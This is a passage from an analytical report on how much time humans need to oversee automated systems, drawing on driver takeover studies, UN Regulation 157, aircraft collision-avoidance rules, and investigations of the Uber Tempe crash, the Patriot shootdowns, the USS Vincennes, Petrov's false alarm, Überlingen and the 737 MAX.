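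Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, tested drivers in a simulator with a full car cab inside a moving dome. The 20 participants answered trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove, believing that a high score would earn them $15. The car prompted them to take over 5 to 30 seconds before a situation that required their help, such as a slow vehicle ahead. After physically taking control, they took another 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal driving. Schwarz and colleagues also cite earlier work in which drivers needed about 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 to stabilise the car completely.

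Unsteady driving is only an indirect sign of poor understanding, because anyone swerving around a slow lorry will steer more than usual. But another simulator experiment that Schwarz and colleagues describe supports the same conclusion. Drivers had either 5 or 7 seconds' notice of an obstacle, and could take over within a couple of seconds in both cases. With 5 seconds, they braked more and had less time to check their blind spots, while with 7 they spent some of the extra time deciding what to do.

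Looking at the road doesn't immediately restore control either. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers had to avoid obstacles. Drivers looked further ahead when the car steered than when they steered themselves, but after taking over they drove less steadily and left less time before a possible collision. One explanation is that a driver's eyes normally guide the hands continuously, and automatic steering breaks that connection.

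### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the interval between the request, or the event that made a takeover necessary, and the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies supplied 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures variation among these averages, not among individual drivers.

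The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. In another experiment, people took 0.87 seconds to brake for an obvious red stop sign.

Some of the studies changed one condition and kept the others the same, which gives a better idea of what makes drivers slower or faster:

| Change | Average effect on takeover time |
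|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | 0.29 s slower |
| A request that the driver could anticipate | 0.54 s faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster |

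The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of a handheld device is better established, and much of it may be due to movement. In other work by Zhang, drivers took longer to get their arms back into position than to perceive and process the request.

Drivers take control more slowly when they have more time. Across all the studies, takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how quickly drivers can act from how quickly they want to. Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking the wheel. The same pattern appeared in a test-track study that Schwarz and colleagues cite, where drivers responded to an urgent alert in just over 2 seconds but took 17 seconds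 when the warnings built up in stages with a countdown.

A long takeover time can therefore mean that a driver was distracted or careful. The 2.72-second average includes some people who had already spent time thinking and others who grabbed the wheel without understanding why, so it shouldn't be treated as the time people need, with anything beyond it free for thinking. Zhang and colleagues point out that in several studies, drivers who had little time responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering violently. They conclude that designers should concentrate on giving drivers enough time, for example with sensors that detect problems further ahead, and not necessarily aim for short takeover times.

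#### A worked example

Suppose a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour signals its driver to take over 7 seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle. Hard braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, would stop the car in about 48 metres, a distance it covers in about 1.7 seconds at its original speed. The driver therefore has about 5.3 seconds to start braking.

A driver who takes the average 2.7 seconds has about 2.5 seconds left in that window. A driver holding a phone who takes 1.33 seconds longer has about 1.2 seconds left. That could be enough to glance in a mirror before choosing whether to brake or change lanes, but not to work out whether the request was a false alarm. A driver who takes 6 seconds can no longer avoid the crash by braking.

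As with the nuclear plant operators, the average takeover time is a poor guide to how long slow drivers take. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, stress that individuals may take much longer than the mean and that collisions come from these outliers. The averages also leave out drivers who never reacted, since they had no takeover time to record.

### Drivers who watched and still crashed

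Takeover studies usually give the driver a clear request. Without one, the driver has to realise that the car won't deal with the problem. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes how a team at the carmaker Volvo tested this with 106 drivers in three experiments on a test track. The cars drove themselves very reliably, but the drivers had to supervise them. After 30 minutes, a vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the way.

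Reminders from the car kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it. Neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented these crashes. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers need to understand that they have to act, not just look at the threat. They recommend designing cars that either don't depend on the driver or can't be mistaken by the driver for cars that drive themselves.

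With 76 drivers, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The figure also combines crashes into cars with crashes into bags. Hitting a rubbish bag is a minor crash, and swerving to avoid one on a busy road could be worse. But a driver who saw a stationary car and let their vehicle run into it made a serious mistake, even on a test track.

This resembles the strong form of automation bias, with the car's steady progress serving as advice that all was well. Drivers who were sure the car would brake would probably have spent any extra seconds waiting for it to brake.

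### What simulators leave out

Victor's drivers were in real cars, but only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used one, and nearly all the others used simulators. People in a simulator know they are in an experiment and that something will probably happen, so they may react faster than a driver who has used the same system for a year without incident. Most of the studies also tested the same people in more than one condition, which gave them practice. In the meta-analysis, drivers responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over.

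The lack of danger in a simulator could make participants react more slowly. Someone who knows that a crash can't hurt anyone has less reason to rush and may be more willing to carry on reading when the takeover request sounds. Because expecting an event makes people faster, we can't simply add a second to every simulator result to get a realistic figure.

Fatigue is harder to assess. Zhang and colleagues couldn't analyse drowsiness or the length of automated driving because many studies didn't record them. Volvo's drivers met the obstacle after half an hour, and Schwarz's drives lasted about as long, but a motorist going home late at night may have been in an automated car for three hours. Studies in which people closed their eyes beforehand are a poor substitute, because those people weren't necessarily asleep.

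Simulators are still useful for comparisons. If holding a tablet slows people down in a simulator, it is likely to slow them down on the road too, even if the difference isn't exactly 1.33 seconds. Regulators have to choose a number for how much time is safe, but Zhang and colleagues say their averages can't be used to do that or to predict crashes.

### The 10 seconds in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in a lane at up to 130 kilometres an hour, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. While the system is on, it drives the car, and the driver may be doing something else. When the driver must take over again, the system issues a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a takeover request. It must intensify the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't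 respond, the car begins a controlled stop with its hazard lights flashing, at least 10 seconds after the demand began.

Those 10 seconds are the minimum time the car normally has to wait before it starts slowing to a stop, not the driver's deadline. The car keeps driving during the wait, and the driver can still take over while it is slowing down. The regulation therefore makes up for a slow driver with a holding action, a reversible step that gives the driver more time before an irreversible one.

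For an event that is known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the route, the car has to request a takeover early enough that it can still stop before the event. At 130 kilometres an hour, it covers about 360 metres during the 10-second wait for the driver. The controlled stop should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, which takes another 9 seconds and 160 metres. The request therefore has to come at least 520 metres ahead, unless the car slows down during the wait.

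If an unexpected event occurs, such as missing lane markings, the regulation only requires the car to ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem. If the car has a severe failure, it may begin stopping immediately. If a collision is so close that avoiding it would take braking of at least 5 metres per second squared, the car must brake or swerve by itself, and it may delay handing over control until the danger has passed.

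#### Whether 10 seconds is enough

Some drivers will need more than 10 seconds to take over, even with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. As an invented example, suppose that drivers take 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. If their times followed a bell curve, only one or two drivers in a million would need more than 10 seconds. But reaction times usually have a longer tail of slow responses. A lognormal curve with the same average and standard deviation allows for such a tail, and it puts nearly 3 drivers in 1,000 beyond 10 seconds. The car therefore has to be able to stop by itself when a driver doesn't respond in time.

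The ten-second limit looks less generous next to the 15 to 25 seconds that Schwarz's drivers needed after taking control. A driver could respond in time, switch the system off and then drive badly for a while, and the car would not make a controlled stop. The United Nations text partly addresses this by requiring the system to stay on if the driver only takes hold of the wheel in response to the demand, unless the car also confirms that the driver is attentive. The system must also shut down films and other entertainment on the car's own screens as soon as it issues the demand, but it can't do this on a phone.

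Before it asks the driver to take over, the car monitors whether the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. These signs can show that the driver is awake and present, but not that the driver understands what is wrong. The drivers in Volvo's study would probably have looked available until they hit the object.

The regulation does not require the driver to evaluate the demand before obeying it. Taking over in response to a false alarm usually does little harm, so it makes sense to take the wheel first and find out the reason later. The driver mainly needs to deliberate about what to do next, and may have to do so while already driving.

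#### Which rules apply now

The regulation limited these systems to 60 kilometres an hour until amendments raising the limit came into force in January 2023. According to the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), supplements adopted since then cover matters such as electromagnetic interference and lane changes. The summaries don't mention a change to the 10 seconds.

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. An official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects them to take effect in January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are already approved under the new rules. The regulation's 10 seconds may therefore not apply to every new car that drives itself on a motorway.

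They don't apply to cars that drivers have to supervise, like the ones in the Volvo experiment. Those come under Regulation 171, which leaves responsibility with the driver, according to its text on EUR-Lex. Supervising seems harder, because the driver may get no request to take over at all. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA warns against underestimating what these systems demand of people.

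### Waiting once the car has stopped

People usually have more time to think when a car has stopped, but they may not use it. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026) reports an experiment with remote operators, who watch over automated vehicles from a distance and step in when one needs help. Their display showed how likely each vehicle was to need their help and how long any stopped vehicle had been stationary. A visual alert appeared after a vehicle had been stationary for 10 seconds. The researchers sometimes removed the alert. Operators then became more likely to intervene, although the researchers had expected them to miss more vehicles that needed help.

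The researchers conclude that the display reassured people that doing nothing could be the right response. It's also possible that operators who couldn't rely on an alert intervened early to be safe. Either way, the alert seems to have worked partly by making operators more willing to wait. Using a timer this way may be better than counting down to a deadline, at least when the vehicle isn't blocking a junction or an ambulance.

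### Collision commands in the cockpit

Airline pilots get a more demanding kind of alert from equipment that tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft, most commonly TCAS II. It first announces traffic so that the pilots can look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. If the danger increases, it issues a resolution advisory, which despite its name is a command, such as "Climb" or "Descend". The command usually comes 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, depending on altitude.

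The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, assesses such systems using a model of a standard pilot who starts to respond within 5 seconds of the first command and within 2.5 seconds if the command is strengthened or reversed. Unlike the 10 seconds for cars, these figures include no allowance for a slow response, because the pilot generally has to carry out the manoeuvre. Some newer Airbus aircraft can fly it on autopilot.

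When a pilot has 25 seconds to avoid another aircraft, each second of delay reduces the separation the pilot can gain, because the aircraft needs that time to move. A typical command is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If the pilot responds after 5 seconds, the aircraft has 20 seconds to climb and gains about 500 feet, ignoring the short time it takes to build up speed. If the pilot spends another 10 seconds checking the command, the aircraft gains only about 250 feet.

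#### Why pilots should comply first

Pilots also have little to check the command against. They may not see the other aircraft, or may be looking at the wrong one, and at night or in haze its height and direction are hard to judge. A controller's radar picture updates only every few seconds. When both aircraft carry the equipment, the two systems coordinate so that one crew gets a command to climb and the other gets a command to descend. A pilot who thinks it over and chooses the opposite direction may steer into the path of the other aircraft, which is correctly following its own command.

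Engineers and regulators did the deliberating in advance. They spent years deciding how close is too close, how many unnecessary commands to accept, and which manoeuvre works best in which encounter. They could test the rules on huge numbers of simulated encounters and argue about the results. In ACAS X, a newer family of systems, computers work out the advice for a vast range of situations beforehand and store it in tables. A pilot who reconsiders a command with 25 seconds left has less information and far less time than the engineers and regulators had. ICAO therefore tells pilots to follow the command immediately, even if a controller instructs them otherwise. Such a conflict contributed to the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany.

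#### The exceptions

Pilots still have to use their judgement. ICAO's instruction has an exception for when following the command would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority over the command. An aircraft that has lost an engine may not be able to climb at the required rate, and a pilot who pulled up anyway could cause a different accident from the one they were trying to avoid.

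This is a good reason not to demand blind obedience, but it doesn't require pilots to deliberate much at the time. The order of priority among warnings is a rule set in advance. Pilots can practise recognising a stall or a failed engine until they can do it in a second or two, much like Klein's fire commanders. The remaining exceptions are harder because no list can cover every way a manoeuvre might be dangerous.

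The exceptions mostly concern the pilot's own aircraft, where the crew may know about a problem the collision system doesn't take into account, such as a damaged engine or a nearly stalled wing. The crew has no such advantage in predicting the other aircraft's path, so "I can see it and we'll miss" is a much weaker reason to ignore the command than "we can't climb".

In 2007, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory described radar records from the Boston area in which many pilots responded more slowly or gently than the collision-avoidance system's design assumed. Some moved in the direction opposite to the command, perhaps because they had seen the other aircraft and decided that it was unnecessary to comply. Some of them may have been right about that encounter, but the other aircraft's system would have been operating on the assumption that they would comply.

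## Accident and incident investigations

Radar records can show that pilots ignored a collision-avoidance command, but they rarely show why. Accident investigators can often find out, because they have cockpit recordings and computer logs and can question survivors. They can also trace decisions that other people made months earlier about settings, staffing and alarms.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

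On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system got into difficulty. In the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras:

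| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.2 | The system switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a bend, 74 metres from the point of impact |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency but suppresses braking for one second, without an alert |
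| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The only alarm came when the car was less than 4 metres from the woman, too late for anyone to act on it. The operator could have prevented the crash only by watching the road herself.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start braking. This may be slightly too low, because it subtracts the full 2.1 seconds the car would have taken to stop. A braking car covers only half the distance it would cover in the same time at constant speed, so if the brakes had worked at full force immediately, braking 1.1 seconds before the expected impact would have been just enough. An attentive operator would then have had roughly 3 to 4.5 seconds.

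Either way, the operator had time to see a pedestrian and brake, but little time to consider whether the car had detected her. Uber expected its operators to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not merely because the system had misclassified something. An operator who waited to be sure of that could have used up most of the time available to brake.

#### Choices Uber made earlier

The NTSB gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show and looked down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB also lists choices that made the car's safety depend on her attention.

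Uber's engineers suppressed braking for one second because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily, a reasonable worry with an experimental system. But the one-second delay was also meant to give the operator time to take over, and she got no signal when it started.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes while its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Volvo's system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the car would have missed the woman in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so their results are probably optimistic,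 but in a test on a closed course, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed down a lot.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and another to record unusual events on a laptop. It then moved the recording to a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Managers could check on operators through a camera inside the car, but they rarely did unless somebody reported a problem. The operator in the crash had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Some operators in her position probably got bored.

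After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, stopped suppressing the brakes and left Volvo's safety systems on.

### The Patriot shootdowns in Iraq

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing three people. The crew had more than a few seconds to act in at least the first case.

On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was heading straight for them. The crew sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

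According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. They could have tested the classification by holding fire, because the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew who believe a missile is about to hit them have a strong reason not to wait, and the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

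The crew also had little else to test the system's classification against. The missing reply wasn't independent evidence, because the system had already used it to classify the Tornado as a missile. The battery could query aircraft with only one of two identification codes, since nobody had loaded the other. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of friendly flights. Waiting another 30 seconds might have helped, though perhaps not by giving the crew more time to think.

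The Ministry of Defence lists eight contributory factors, most of which concern decisions made before that minute. For instance, the system's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world. Criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have might have excluded the Tornado. The planners of the route back to base had also not taken the Patriot batteries into account. In *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributes the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty transponder and finds no negligence. The two explanations are compatible, but the American one makes the shootdown sound like an equipment failure that nobody could have planned for.

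#### Few missiles and many friendly aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and only 9 engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days of the war. If, hypothetically, the system mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about 4 false warnings alongside the 9 real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. If it mistook one flight in 1,000, about four-fifths would be wrong.

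This is only a rough illustration, because not every flight passed near a Patriot battery. But it shows how crews could have good reason to doubt a warning even from a very accurate system. The Defense Science Board concluded that largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for that war, and it recommended giving operators more control.

#### A second look that fired a missile

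After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any missile launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the 1970s, reports that the batteries stayed in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless somebody stops it, but put their launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until a person made a launcher ready. This was a sensible temporary measure that in effect restored the need for human approval.

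On 2 April, the system falsely reported a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The officer either did not know that his order would authorise a shot or forgot under pressure. A clear indication that "ready" meant "fire" might have helped him more than extra time to think.

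Accounts of the false missile differ. Hawley attributes it to electromagnetic interference. US Central Command's summary, in a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, indicates that a battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and that a coordination centre then made the same mistake. Comparing the track with known friendly flights might have revealed the error if the track was a real aircraft, but if there was no aircraft there, the comparison might have found no match and made a missile seem more plausible.

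After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to get authorisation first, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the harm the delay would have caused is unknown.

### Seven minutes on the USS Vincennes

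On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry produced the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

The airliner took off at 10:17 local time from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian military also used, and appeared on the ship's radar almost immediately. The ship fired a little over seven minutes later. The captain, Will Rogers, was aware of the aircraft as a possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds of that time.

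The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed through a civilian air corridor. The crew misread the data and concluded that a fighter was descending towards them at high speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. They also believed the aircraft had transmitted a military identification code. The inquiry found that it had been sending a civilian one, according to the ADST, an association that collects American diplomats' recollections. The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

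The crew would have done better to believe the machine's data, so this wasn't overreliance in the usual sense. They expected an attack because they had received intelligence warnings and reports of F-14 fighters at Bandar Abbas. The inquiry's psychologists called what followed "scenario fulfilment", meaning that people distorted new information to fit the story they already had in mind.

#### Whether the crew could have checked

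The airliner had climbed to about 13,500 feet by the time the missiles hit it, so it had gained an average of nearly 600 feet every 20 seconds. Anyone who compared two altitude readings 20 seconds apart should have been able to tell that it was not diving.

The large screens in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to read the altitude from a small display and work out the change themselves, during a gun battle, while the ship was turning sharply. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Navy afterwards planned to modify the displays and to test Aegis operators psychologically. A display that shows the word "climbing" seems a better remedy than testing, since it would help even a calm operator.

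Other evidence was available too. A crew member checked a timetable of civilian flights but missed this one, which was running late. Someone in the control room suggested it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, watched the same aircraft and decided it was no threat, partly because he had not detected the kind of radar a fighter would use to attack. His ship was not in the gun battle, which must have made it easier for him to think.

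Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but let it come to about 10, which gave him roughly another minute and a half. During that time, his crew kept telling him that it was descending and speeding up. This resembles the case in the drift-diffusion model where the evidence drifts towards the wrong answer, so more time makes a person more certain of a mistake.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

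The best-known example of a person doubting a machine under time pressure took place in a Soviet bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983. According to *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book about autonomous weapons, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner just over three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and feared retaliation. Shortly after midnight, a new satellite warning system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then reported four more.

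Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. A missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive. He decided within minutes to report a malfunction. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had fooled the satellites.

Petrov explained his reasoning in interviews many years later. He thought a real American attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. He didn't fully trust Oko because it was new, and operators who monitored other data had seen no missiles. He also admitted he wasn't sure, and put the odds at about even.

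| | Rogers on the Vincennes | Petrov in the bunker |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Several minutes |
| What the machine indicated | A climbing aircraft, which the crew misread | Five missile launches |
| Other evidence | A timetable, another ship's judgement and the altitude readings | No confirmation from other operators, and an implausibly small attack |
| Information from colleagues | Mostly repeated the error | Supported his doubts |
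| Cost of waiting | The possible loss of his ship | Less warning for Soviet leaders, though radar could still detect the missiles later |
| Choices | Fire or wait | Report an attack, report a malfunction or wait for confirmation |

Petrov had a few more minutes than Rogers, but it helped him more that he had evidence from outside the system he doubted and an engineer's understanding of how that system might fail. He also wasn't the last safeguard. His report would have gone through other officers before any launch, and ground radar would have picked up real missiles before they landed. Some historians therefore doubt that a wrong report from Petrov would have started a war.

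In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) observes that people who want a human in the loop presumably imagine somebody like Petrov. He is a misleading model for most oversight, including the AI-assisted targeting that Keating discusses. A reviewer who has only the machine's summary and a few seconds can't reason as Petrov did, however sceptical they are. Petrov's own scepticism would also look like negligence if he had been wrong.

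### Überlingen, where human instructions caused harm

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a cargo Boeing were flying towards the same point at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried collision-avoidance equipment that coordinates commands between aircraft. The Tupolev's crew received a correct command from this equipment and a wrong instruction from an air traffic controller, and followed the controller. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

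Germany's accident investigation bureau published this sequence in 2004:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a warning about nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The equipment commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | The equipment tells the Boeing to descend faster |
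| 8 | The equipment tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The controller's first instruction was reasonable given what he knew. He saw two aircraft on a collision course and told one to descend, seven seconds before either received a command from its onboard equipment. The danger came when the equipment commanded the Boeing to descend as well. The controller did not know about that command, and the Boeing's crew, who followed it promptly, did not manage to tell him until it was too late.

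The Tupolev's crew had both sources of advice. On the cockpit recording, the co-pilot points out the equipment's instruction to climb, and another pilot replies that the controller is guiding them down. The crew had 36 seconds to resolve the contradiction, a fairly long time in this kind of emergency, but no quick way to find out which source was right. The controller told them the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left, so looking out of the window may have confused them further.

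More deliberation would not have reliably helped the crew, who needed to know beforehand which instruction to follow. Their manuals were contradictory. One passage prohibited manoeuvres against the equipment's command, while another described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding a collision. This ambiguity was a known hazard because a similar conflict had nearly caused two Japanese airliners to collide in 2001.

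The controller's employer had also left him with too little time. He was working at two screens while his only colleague rested, which the company had tolerated at night for years. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone line and the visual warning that would normally have alerted him to the conflict. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their equipment and tried repeatedly to call him, but couldn't get through. With a second controller or a working telephone, somebody would probably have noticed the conflict minutes earlier, when a small change of altitude would have resolved it.

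The Überlingen collision is a good argument against letting people improvise when commands conflict, but the next major failure of a cockpit system showed that they should not obey every machine either.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAX airliners with new software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor failed, the software kept pushing the nose down because it calculated that the nose was dangerously high.

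Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the movement, pull back on the controls, correct the tail with an electric switch and, if necessary, use a known procedure to cut off power to the motor. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that federal guidelines were based on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. It also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic".

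MCAS moved the tail by about 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees each time. A pilot who stopped it after four seconds would have about 1.1 degrees to correct, compared with the full 2.5 degrees after 10 seconds. If the pilot used the electric switch to correct the tail, MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

#### What the crews faced

The assumption was that the movement of the tail would be an isolated problem. When Boeing tested pilots' responses, it did not simulate the alarms that a failed sensor would also cause. In the real aircraft, the captain's control column shook noisily to warn of a stall, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. Each of these problems had its own checklist. The Lion Air 610 pilots also didn't know MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual.

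The minimum time pilots needed to understand an MCAS failure was much longer than Boeing had assumed. The Lion Air crew had about 11 minutes in the air, but they spent much of that time flying by hand, talking to controllers and looking for the right checklist while the captain corrected the tail more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and they lost control of the aircraft soon afterwards. They could have compared the captain's instruments with the first officer's, which were working from a healthy sensor, and seen that something was wrong with one side. But this would not have shown them that hidden software was moving the tail because of it.

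The Ethiopian crew knew more because Boeing and the US aviation regulator had reminded pilots after the first crash how to cut off the motor. The first officer suggested doing so about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated, and the captain agreed. By then, the tail was far out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast. The pilots couldn't turn the manual wheel that should have corrected the tail's position, probably because the force of the air was too great. They appear to have turned the motor's power back on so they could use the electric switch, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

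American investigators later argued that the Ethiopian crew had contributed to the accident by leaving the engines at take-off power. The criticism is fair, and a crew that slowed down sooner might have survived. But a safety case shouldn't depend on every crew diagnosing an unfamiliar failure in four seconds and then performing well for several minutes while alarms sound. The redesigned software compares two sensors and activates only once per event, so pilots have less to diagnose.

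### What accident reports leave out

None of these investigations can show how often people oversee machines successfully when time is short. Suppose machines give bad advice 1,000 times, people catch 990 of the mistakes, and the other ten lead to accidents. Investigators would write ten reports about people who failed. They would also write ten reports if machines gave bad advice only ten times and people caught none of the mistakes. The two sets of reports could look the same, even though people caught 99% of the mistakes in the first case.

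Research that draws its cases from accident records can show how crews go wrong, but not how often. *Meaning-less Human Control*, an academic report on air defence, examines the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns and the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, all of which were failures. Hawley gives something closer to a rate, reporting that 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements in the Iraq war hit friendly aircraft. But that figure covers only the times the system fired and leaves out any false targets that crews correctly ignored.

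Investigators also know the outcome, which makes it easy to pick out the signals that pointed to the truth. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 case because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias.

A warning written before an accident is stronger evidence than an explanation invented afterwards. In 1992, Hawley wrote an unpublished paper about the dangers of relying on automation in air defence. He says that a specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had predicted what happened in Iraq. However, this account comes from Hawley himself, and nobody has counted the similar warnings that never came true.

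The people involved in an incident, and their superiors, often give unreliable accounts of it. American officials first claimed that Flight 655 was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the inquiry found it was flying more slowly, climbing, and inside the corridor. The operator in Tempe said that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed that she hadn't. Petrov's account has had no comparable public check, so his reasoning is less certain than the decision he made.

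A crew that recovers from a failure may also record too little to help the next crew. The evening before Lion Air 610 crashed, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, but a third pilot was in the cockpit, and the captain eventually cut off the power to the tail motor. They landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log mentioned the conflicting speed and altitude readings, but not the stall warning or that the captain had cut off the motor's power. Engineers worked on the problems in the log, and the next crew took off in the morning as Flight 610.

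## Records of human review in use: targeting, insurance claims and software agents

Investigators arrive after something has gone wrong, so they seldom see how people check a machine's advice on an ordinary day. Company spreadsheets, software logs and reviewers' recollections give some idea of these routine checks, and several of these records describe people approving a machine's output within seconds. An incoming missile may leave only seconds to decide, but in most of these records an organisation set the pace and could have chosen a slower one.

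### Seventy-two seconds a case

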